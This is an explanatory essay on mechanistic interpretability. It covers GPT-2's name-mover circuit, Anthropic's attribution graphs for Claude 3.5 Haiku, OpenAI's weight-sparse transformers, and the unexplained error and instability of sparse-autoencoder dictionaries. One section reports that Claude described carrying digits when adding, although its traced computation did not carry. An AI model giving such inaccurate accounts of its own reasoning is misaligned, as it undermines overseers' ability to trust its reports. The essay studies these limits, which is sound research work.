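
To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences about three unrelated names. They measured F, the average score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. F was 3.56 for the full model, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit alone kept 87% of it. Removing each head in the circuit also changed F by at least 1% under some combination of other removals.

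These are good results, but another of the team's tests went badly. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms that work in parallel, and a researcher finds only one. The circuit will perform perfectly and still be half the story. To catch this, the team removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compared what was left:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

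If the circuit is complete, removing any set K of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model equally. This held for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the sets that made the two differ most, they found some with an incompleteness (the gap between the two scores) of 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

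When the team switched off all three name mover heads, the score fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the model's score about as well as the full circuit did, so a researcher who stopped at the first faithful circuit would have missed the backup heads. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

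The team also didn't explain what the MLPs do. Switching off any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but with all of them switched off the model couldn't do the task, so they do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe.

The circuit works by spotting repeated names, so the team predicted that adding a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well would fool the model. With that sentence added, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. The team admitted that someone could have found the trick without the circuit.

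*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) revisits the same task and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The most likely reason is that Wang's team only checked which of the two names scored higher. Their circuit explains how the model chooses between those names, but the model can still fail by producing neither.

### Building an attribution graph

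Naming 26 heads took a team of researchers a great deal of work, and attention heads are large parts that do different things in different texts. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from features instead and produces a diagram for any prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one of these attribution graphs:

1. Train a replacement for the MLPs. It is a dictionary of features called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.
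2. Pick a prompt and run the original model on it. Wherever the replacement gets an MLP's output wrong, add the difference back as an error node, which nobody can interpret.
3. Copy the attention patterns from that run and hold them fixed. With the error nodes in place, the patched-up model now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow between two features wherever one affects the other. Its strength is the activation of the earlier feature times the weight that connects them.
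5. Delete the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arrows easy to calculate, because each feature's input is then the sum of the contributions from the arrows that lead to it. If "Dallas" is active at 2 and its weight to "Texas" is 1.5, the arrow contributes 3, and the researcher can see its share of the total.

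Without the corrections in steps 2 and 3, the replacement only roughly copies the original model. For a small 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features gave the same most likely token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model. The corrections guarantee an exact match, so the match is not evidence that the features work the way the model does.

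The graphs are also large. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, and pruning often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the team's measure of completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58. The simple diagrams in the published examples were made by pruning the graphs and grouping related features by hand.

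This is why the team treats a graph as a hypothesis and tests it on the original model. They push a group of features to the opposite of its normal value and check whether the features further along the graph, and the final answer, change as the graph predicts. Overall, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The predictions are reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse over many layers. The tests are also somewhat generous, since the team usually changes several features at once, tries different layers and reports the layer with the largest effect.

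The athlete prompt from Pythia 2.8B can also be traced in the 18-layer model, which answers "basketball" with 65% confidence when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Its graph has two main routes. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and raises the score of basketball in particular. Suppressing either route damaged the answer and left the other route mostly unchanged. The step that retrieves Jordan's sport was again hard to follow. The features around "Jordan" include some for celebrities in general and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player.

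### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Much clearer results came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or worked out the state and then its capital.

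The graph contains both a path through Texas and a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin. On the first path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features make the model more likely to answer "Austin".

The team then tested the steps on the real model:

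| Change to the model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress the "name a capital" features | The model completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The last result, in which replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento", is the most convincing. The California features came from a separate prompt about Oakland, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the new answer. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, although some of them needed a stronger intervention, so the Texas step seems to work most readily with states.

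The finding also holds outside Anthropic. According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues, who studied neurons, found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Two teams have therefore found much the same two steps by analyzing different parts of models from different companies. This is one kind of question, though, and a rather easy one, because the intermediate answer is a single famous place.

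### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

For "36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses two routes at the same time. One makes a rough estimate, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. The only number ending in 5 within five of 92 is 95, so together the routes give the exact answer.

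The model needs a separate feature for "6 plus 9" because of how its parts add up their inputs. Suppose a single feature should respond to any two digits that sum to 5, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is one amount for the first digit plus another for the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same combined total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both totals contain the same four amounts. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, where it shouldn't be. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the model needs an intermediate step, and it uses something like the addition table children memorize.

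Interventions on the model mostly supported this. When the team suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. When they suppressed the feature for the final 9 in 59, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the ones place would predict 92. Throughout, the rough estimate near 92 barely changed.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as taught in school. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two routes as before and nothing like carrying. Someone who carries has to add the ones before working out the tens digit. In Claude, disturbing the ones route hardly affected the estimate, so the estimate doesn't seem to depend on a carry.

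Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each ability. It learned to add because adding correctly lowered its loss, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying. Nothing in training linked the explanation to the method. This is a single sum in a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how often a model's explanations are wrong, but it is a clear case where asking the model would have produced a confident, false answer.

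The "6 plus 9" feature is also evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one prompt. The team found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 was due to end at minute 45. The feature was active in academic references too, such as one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The model apparently gets the year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the team swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the model uses its addition features to get 9, then multiplies that by 3. Other features recognise the type of expression and stop the model from giving 9 as the answer.

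The link to the small addition network is looser. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found that language models store numbers partly by their remainders, which fits the clock method. Haiku's last-digit route resembles a single wave with a period of ten, but other important features, such as one for results beginning with 95, don't fit this pattern.

Addition also showed how easily people mislabel features. By testing every pair of numbers below 100, the team could see exactly what each feature did, and they found many mistakes they had made when judging from example texts alone. For example, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented sums ending in 5. Such errors would be much harder to notice in a feature related to refusing a request, because nobody can list every input for it.

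### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify precisely. The published cases come from that quarter, and the team says that even in those cases it describes a small fraction of what the model does.

The most important gap is attention. The graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but they copy the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why the model attended to those words. On some prompts this leaves out everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that is active after the letter B when that option is correct. It doesn't show how the model identified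 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention step. Similarly, when a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph attributes the next word to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers had understood that mechanism years earlier by studying attention heads, so in this respect the newer method explains less than the older one.

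The graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be needed to explain a response. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented athlete, Haiku replies that it doesn't know him. The team found that "can't answer" features are normally active and that features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model does answer a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. With tens of millions of inactive features, it isn't obvious where to start looking.

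Each graph also covers only one prompt. In principle, the weights between features would give a wiring diagram for all prompts, but millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly all of them have some connection to one another. Many of the strongest connections join features that never occur together in real text. The team could interpret this general diagram for two-digit sums but little else.

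Other researchers have since extended the method, and Anthropic has released its tools for openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The earlier findings about Dallas, in Claude and in Llama, depended on people interpreting the graphs by hand, and two later projects automated part of that work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B, and had a language model write variations on the Dallas prompt to help work out what the features do. *ADAG* automated more of the process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including grouping the parts and describing each group in words. But the Gemma work also held attention fixed, and both projects tested their methods on questions about capitals, where people already knew what the answer should look like.

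In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow and develop reasoning that nobody can trace. The circuits recovered so far support that concern, since most of the well-checked ones cover a single short answer from a model that was no longer the most capable when researchers studied it.

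### Training a network so that people can follow it

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new networks in which almost all the weights are zero, instead of untangling an ordinary network. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it became harder to spread a concept over many neurons. Leo Gao relied on this approach when he defended the ambitious version of interpretability.

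The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether text that opened with a double quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on general Python code. Removing only the circuit badly hurt performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

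The paper draws all 12 parts and 9 connections of the quotation-mark circuit, which together fully explain the computation for this task. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the network, one attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

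A circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two is more revealing because it has a flaw. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2 and one bracket averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, so the circuit should mistake a nested list for a simple one.

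The full model did make this mistake on long lists. The team could cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused the first mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, so those models probably count brackets in a similar way. The long-list result is better evidence of understanding than the extra "Mary" in GPT-2, because it is hard to see why anyone who didn't know about the average would have expected a longer list to cause the mistake.

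The team interpreted by hand three circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The two neurons and the attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team hoped that researchers could understand such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. The bracket circuit's main parts have 283 connections, and the parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217, so the team doubted that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other things.

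The sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger sparse models improved on both counts, but the team couldn't get past tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. They say these networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, which would rule out building a leading model this way. They propose instead a series of readable models, up to about the ability of GPT-3.

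The inefficiency of sparse models would matter less if they could help explain ordinary ones. The team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary. The results show that the two models share some concepts, but not that the ordinary model combines them in the same way.

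A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. Its automated tests could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in a sparse model that writes code, but far fewer in ordinary models, including the small Pythia-70m. This is encouraging for Gao's programme, since a complete account would have to include the weights, but less so for understanding the models people use, which are ordinary ones.

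Gao and colleagues also raise the pessimistic possibility that capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Hendrycks and Hiscott would agree. A circuit for quotation marks is no evidence against this view, and the addition circuit and the Dallas case are only weak evidence against it, because arithmetic and geography have simple steps to find.

A fairer test would start with a few hundred prompts drawn at random from ordinary use of a current commercial model, before anyone knows which ones the tools handle well. For each prompt, researchers would name the intermediate steps, including why the model attended to the words it did, and predict how the answer changes when someone alters each step. Other people would run the experiments and count the successes. Anthropic's figure of about a quarter comes from its own prompts and its own judgment of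 which results were satisfying. If outsiders confirmed a larger share, and the share held steady or rose from one generation of models to the next, *Zoom In* would be right that people can understand circuits in general. If the share shrank as models became more capable, or if only models built with very few connections passed, the successes so far would be the easy cases.

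## How much the explanations leave out

No dictionary of features rebuilds a network's activations perfectly, which is why Anthropic's attribution graphs need error nodes. Researchers can mostly ignore the unexplained remainder if it is small and random, but if it is large or includes rare things that change what the network does, Hendrycks and Hiscott are right to worry about exceptions, even if the rest is readable. The three common ways to measure the remainder can give very different results for the same dictionary.

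### Measuring the remainder

*Variance unexplained* compares the rebuilt activations x̂ with the real ones x:

variance unexplained = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation list, and both sums run over many tokens. A score of 0.25 means the squared errors total a quarter of what they would be if every guess were the average. The measure depends only on the size of the errors, so a large error that has no effect on the network's output raises the score more than a small error that changes the answer.

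*Added loss* measures the damage to the network's predictions. Researchers run the network, swap the rebuilt activations for the real ones at one layer, and let the later layers finish. They often restate the result as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L(x̂) − L(x)) / (L(0) − L(x))

L(x) is the normal loss, L(x̂) is the loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L(0) is the loss when those activations are all set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the dictionary recovers 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%, of the loss. The score is high mainly because zeroing the layer makes the network predict so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

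*Compute equivalent* is the computing power needed to train an ordinary model that predicts as well as the network does after the swap. If a model trained with a tenth of the network's computing power also has a loss of 2.2, then swapping in the dictionary that recovered 98% of the loss loses the benefit of the other nine tenths. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, and in this example a tenfold increase lowered it by only 0.2, so the result doesn't mean that the dictionary captures a tenth of what the network can do.

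### One dictionary for GPT-4

The most useful case is a dictionary with 16 million entries that OpenAI built for GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. The dictionary uses a design called TopK, which keeps the k strongest entries on each token and sets the rest to zero.

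When the team swapped the rebuilt activations into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% when measured against replacing the activations with zeros. The team put that score in a footnote because they thought this measure gave high scores to even very poor explanations.

For the variance, the team fitted a formula to smaller GPT-4 dictionaries with n entries, k of them active on each token:

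variance unexplained = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 16 million entries, of which 32 are active, the formula gives 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. With 256 active, it gives 0.04 + 0.17 = 0.21. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the formula describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving, and OpenAI lacked the computing power to train the largest one that long.

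| Measure | Result for the GPT-4 dictionary |
|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | Roughly 21–30%, by the fitted formula |
| Loss recovered, compared with zeros | 98.2% |
| Compute equivalent | About 10% of GPT-4's |

These scores measure how well the dictionary copies one layer of GPT-4, whether or not people can read its entries, so they don't show how much of GPT-4 anyone understands. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that many entries were active with no clear pattern and that the company had no good way to check its interpretations. The layers before and after the swap also ran as usual, so the score could be high without anyone explaining what those layers do.

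A dictionary could even get a perfect score without explaining anything. Gao and his co-authors point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active entry, by having an entry for each possible case. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table as large as the thing it was supposed to explain.

The team also tried to measure understanding more directly in the much smaller GPT-2. A program wrote a short rule for each entry, such as a pattern of words with gaps, and the team used these rules instead of the real activations to decide when each entry was active. GPT-2 then predicted better than it would have if the team had explained only which word tends to follow which. That is a weak standard, but the rules could describe only patterns of tokens, so they must have missed much that a person could have put into words.

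### Why the figures don't combine

The published results can't be combined into one percentage for the whole field. Anthropic's figure of at least 65% of the variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the middle of that model, while OpenAI's formula describes a later point in GPT-4. Allowing more dictionary entries to be active lowers the error without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Larger models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a good result on GPT-2 is weak evidence about GPT-4.

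The choice of tokens also affects these measurements. In GPT-2, activations at the first token of a text are more than ten times larger than elsewhere in most layers, and dictionaries rebuild them unusually well by the variance measure. Yet Gao and colleagues found that swapping in the rebuilt activations raised the loss more at that position than at others.

Other published figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one number. Goodfire found that loss rose only slightly after it switched off most neuron activations, which indicates how many neurons matter on a given pass. Anthropic estimated that about a quarter of prompts gave a satisfying graph.

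A claim that researchers understand "under 5%" of a language model has no clear meaning until someone says what it is 5% of. For the GPT-4 dictionary, the figure could be 98%, between 70% and 79%, or 10%, depending on the measure, and none of these figures measures whether people can understand the entries. If a network holds a hundred times more concepts than anyone has found, the share of concepts found could be less than 1%. The claim may express a reasonable sense that most of the work remains, but nobody can check it or use it to measure progress.

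### What the error consists of

The second term in OpenAI's formula doesn't depend on the number of dictionary entries, so according to the formula, some error would remain however large the dictionary became. This surprised the team, because a big enough dictionary can in principle reproduce any activation. They guessed that activations contain some material with little structure, perhaps even noise, which sparse entries describe badly.

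Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the original activations. They used dictionaries that other teams had published for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activation lists from ordinary text, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the activations, and tested it on 97,000 lists that they had not used for fitting.

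A simple missing feature would leave this kind of predictable error. If the dictionary lacks an entry for "basketball", the error on a text about basketball contains the basketball direction, scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A weighted sum of the activations can recover that strength, so a linear map can predict that part of the error.

The map predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was more predictable, with a weighted sum accounting for 70–95% of its variance. Engels and colleagues also tested whether the map was only correcting for dictionaries' tendency to produce activations that are slightly too small. If so, its prediction would have pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the activations, but the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was only about 0.5.

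They could then split every activation list into three parts:

x = dictionary's reconstruction + linear error + non-linear error

As dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank, as expected if larger dictionaries were picking up missing features. In the middle layers, the non-linear error stayed roughly the same size when the number of active entries was fixed. In some other layers it fell slightly. If the middle-layer trend continues, larger dictionaries will never remove the non-linear error.

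To find out whether the linear and non-linear errors differ in kind, the team took one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B in which the two were about equal in size and trained a new dictionary on each. The dictionary for the non-linear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its entries scored about five percentage points lower on automated tests of interpretability. Both differences fit the claim that non-linear error contains few undiscovered features. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it isn't strong, because the differences are small and come from one starting dictionary.

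Whatever the non-linear error is, it affects the model's predictions. When the team added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so removing non-linear error damages the predictions about as much as removing an equal amount of the other kind.

Better methods removed only some of the error. A slower, more careful way of choosing which dictionary entries should be active cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% and left the non-linear error almost unchanged. Dictionaries for the parts of the network just before this point could predict 4–14% of the non-linear error, which may help people who trace circuits. The two largest contributions to the loss are therefore still undiscovered features and a component that nobody can describe.

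### Dictionaries for one subject

If linear error comes from missing features, a dictionary that covers a narrower range of text should miss fewer of them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby tested this on medical text in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). They argue that a dictionary for all text uses up its limited entries on common, generic patterns.

Researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 to about a million entries on the activations of Gemma 2 models, using some 195,000 medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Google's general dictionaries, and replacing the model's activations with the rebuilt ones harmed its performance less. A smaller share of the remaining error was linear. The entries included clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, and they scored as easier to interpret in both human and automated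 evaluations.

This fits Engels and colleagues' account. Concentrating on one subject removed much of what looked like missing features and left a smaller remainder that was more purely non-linear. O'Neill and colleagues also conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature the subject needs, but their evidence doesn't establish this. About 94% of their examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, a small and tidy part of medicine, and the team put all the examples in the same format so that the dictionary would not use entries on layout.

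The method is also least useful for the most worrying parts of what the explanations leave out. Researchers can collect medical text to study how a model handles diagnoses, but they don't know what text would bring out a hidden dangerous behavior.

### Different seeds, different features

Everything so far assumes that the features in a dictionary belong to the network. Training a dictionary starts from random numbers set by a seed, so if the assumption holds, two seeds should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in a dictionary with 131,000 entries were shared across seeds. They saw similar disagreement in three language models and several dictionary designs. Older designs that penalize the total strength of the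 active features were more stable than TopK, the design OpenAI used for GPT-4. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses.

In the most detailed reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries and a different seed. For an entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an entry pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but few entries were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none.

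The 75% is compatible with the earlier 30%, since the model, the part of the model and the size of the dictionary were all different. When the team removed stable entries, the reconstruction and the model's predictions got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable entries, to allow for how rarely they were active, did little harm. The unstable entries mostly responded to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

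Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable entries are less arbitrary than they look. Suppose one dictionary has four entries along four axes at right angles, and another has these:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each new entry has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old one, so none of them match under the 0.7 rule. Yet both sets can describe any point in the same four-dimensional space. If the network uses that space without favouring particular axes, each training run may produce different ones. This can be expected with the weekday circles, because a circle has no preferred pair of axes.

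In GPT-2, Hu and colleagues found that individual unstable entries rarely reappeared in another dictionary, but the region they occupied did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable entries in one dictionary did almost as well on another. In artificial data with known features, dictionaries found the right region but not the individual features. Hu and colleagues see this as an example of an explanation that holds at a higher level while its details change.

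This is a good reply to the charge that dictionaries find mostly noise, but the region spans around 60% of the layer's effective dimensions, and two explanations that agree only on a region that large agree on little. The unstable entries are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Their small average effect is therefore much less reassuring about rare cases than about typical behaviour.

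One remedy may be to train several dictionaries and keep the entries that recur across them. The team pooled entries from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But some of its entries drifted back towards less stable directions during that training, so those directions seem somewhat useful for reconstruction.

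### Entries that change with the size of the dictionary

A dictionary's contents also depend on how many entries the researcher allows. Larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones lacked, but they also divide existing features into finer ones, as when the single entry for "the" in mathematical writing became several. Only some of the added entries are therefore new discoveries. For this reason, Patrick Leask and his colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionary entries are not the basic units of a network.

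Splitting is defensible when the goal is to find a topic, because the user can pick whichever scale suits the task, much as a traveller chooses between a street map and a road atlas that are both correct. That defence does not work when the goal is to count a network's concepts or to be sure of having removed one.

A related fault, feature absorption, is harder to defend. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that begin with S and another for "snake". Both should be active on the word "snake". But training favors using few entries, so the "snake" entry can absorb the S direction, leaving the S entry inactive. The S entry then looks like a reliable detector of words beginning with S, except that it fails on "snake" for no visible reason. The reconstruction still contains the concept, so none of the three measures of the remainder would register a problem.

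In July 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for cases where a feature was inactive even though its concept was present. This was harder than checking that the concept was present when the feature was active, which had been fairly easy. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of the four concepts the team had examined most closely in Claude 3 Sonnet. The features didn't perfectly match the concepts they were named after. The team found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, though it wasn't clear that this explained all the gaps. They couldn't test the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the best known, because too few of the passages mentioned the bridge.

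### Readable features in untrained networks

In 2025 work described by Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. Automatic methods still found plausible descriptions for the resulting features. A plausible description is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network learned an intelligible concept during training.

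The likely reason is that random weights scramble the information in a text without erasing it. The activations for "basketball" still differ from those for "tax", so a dictionary can learn an entry for each, and a describer who looks at the texts will find a pattern that was already in them. Shi and colleagues discuss a similar case, dictionaries with nearly frozen directions, where the dictionary rather than the network has had little chance to learn.

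Training with several seeds doesn't remove this problem. Two dictionaries for the same untrained network might well agree, because the text is the same for both. But an untrained network makes no sensible predictions for a feature to affect, so experiments that change a feature and watch the output avoid this objection too. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also hard to attribute to scrambled text, since it responds to photographs and to sentences in several languages, which have little in common on the surface.

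Researchers have done those checks for a small number of features, mostly chosen because they were interesting. For the millions of others, it is sensible to compare the trained network with an untrained copy. If 80% of the features were readable in the trained network and 60% in the untrained one, only the 20-point difference would be evidence of something the network had learned.

### Olah's dark matter

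In July 2024, Chris Olah worried in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that his team's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had missed most of the model's features. The dictionary had found about 13 million, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also discuss small coffee shops in the city and say which streets crossed. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features as his team had found. He thought there might also be features for individual memorised passages, and that these could be extremely numerous.

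Olah compared dictionaries to a telescope that first shows the brightest stars and then, as it improves, fainter ones. He suggested that much of the network might stay "effectively unobservable dark matter" because its features are too rare for any dictionary to learn. He expected each of these features to matter little on its own because it comes up so seldom. Engels and colleagues later used "dark matter" more broadly, for all the error that dictionaries leave.

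A feature that appears once in a billion tokens would occur about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used to train its dictionary on GPT-4. The training method treated an entry as dead if it had been inactive for 10 million tokens, and then pushed it to describe the remaining error. An entry for the rare feature would count as dead almost all the time, so training would keep pushing it to describe something else.

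A smaller check supports Olah's estimate. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but O'Neill and colleagues note that Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, which are far better known than coffee shops. But Olah's reasoning assumes that each piece of knowledge has its own feature. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for a street, a kind of business and a name, and then fewer features would be missing than he thought.

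Later work eased the worry only in part. The medical dictionaries show that researchers can find many more features in a subject they choose in advance. Linear error also shrinks as dictionaries grow, which suggests that at least some of the dark matter consists of ordinary features that larger dictionaries would find. But the non-linear error is another problem, one Olah hadn't mentioned, because it may not be made of features at all. He had hoped for methods that were orders of magnitude more efficient, and none of this work comes close. In October 2026, Hyperdimensional still quoted his remark as the leading pessimistic view and contrasted it with Cammarata's new optimism.

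Explanations based on neurons avoid one kind of omission, because a network has a fixed number of neurons and researchers can list them all. But they can still miss a rare fact that depends on an unusual combination of well-understood neurons, because someone has to find that combination, and there are vastly more combinations than neurons.

A larger version of the borough check could settle how much dark matter there is. Researchers would list several thousand facts that a model can be shown to know, from capital cities to the names of small cafés, and sort them by how often they appear in the training text. For each fact, they would look for a dictionary entry that reappears across seeds, has no equally good counterpart in an untrained copy of the model, and changes the answer when suppressed. They would then repeat the search with larger and larger dictionaries. If the share of rare facts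 with such an entry rose steadily, recovering the remaining dark matter would mostly require more money. If the share stayed near zero while the model still answered correctly, Olah's fear would be justified, and researchers would need a method other than building larger dictionaries.

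## Whether the concepts found are human ones

If researchers found a dictionary entry for every capital city, London borough and coffee shop, they would have shown that much of a model's knowledge is readable. But the model could also use concepts that nobody has named, and a search that starts from a list of human facts would miss them. The claim that networks are alien therefore needs separate evidence. The clock-arithmetic network already shows that a method can be readable and still unlike what a person would do.

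### Agreement between networks

A concept that forms in many networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and his colleagues looked for such concepts in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. They compared the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Directions in activation space match better across networks than neurons do, as Anthropic showed with dictionaries of features from two one-layer transformers. Networks may learn similar features but spread them over their neurons differently.

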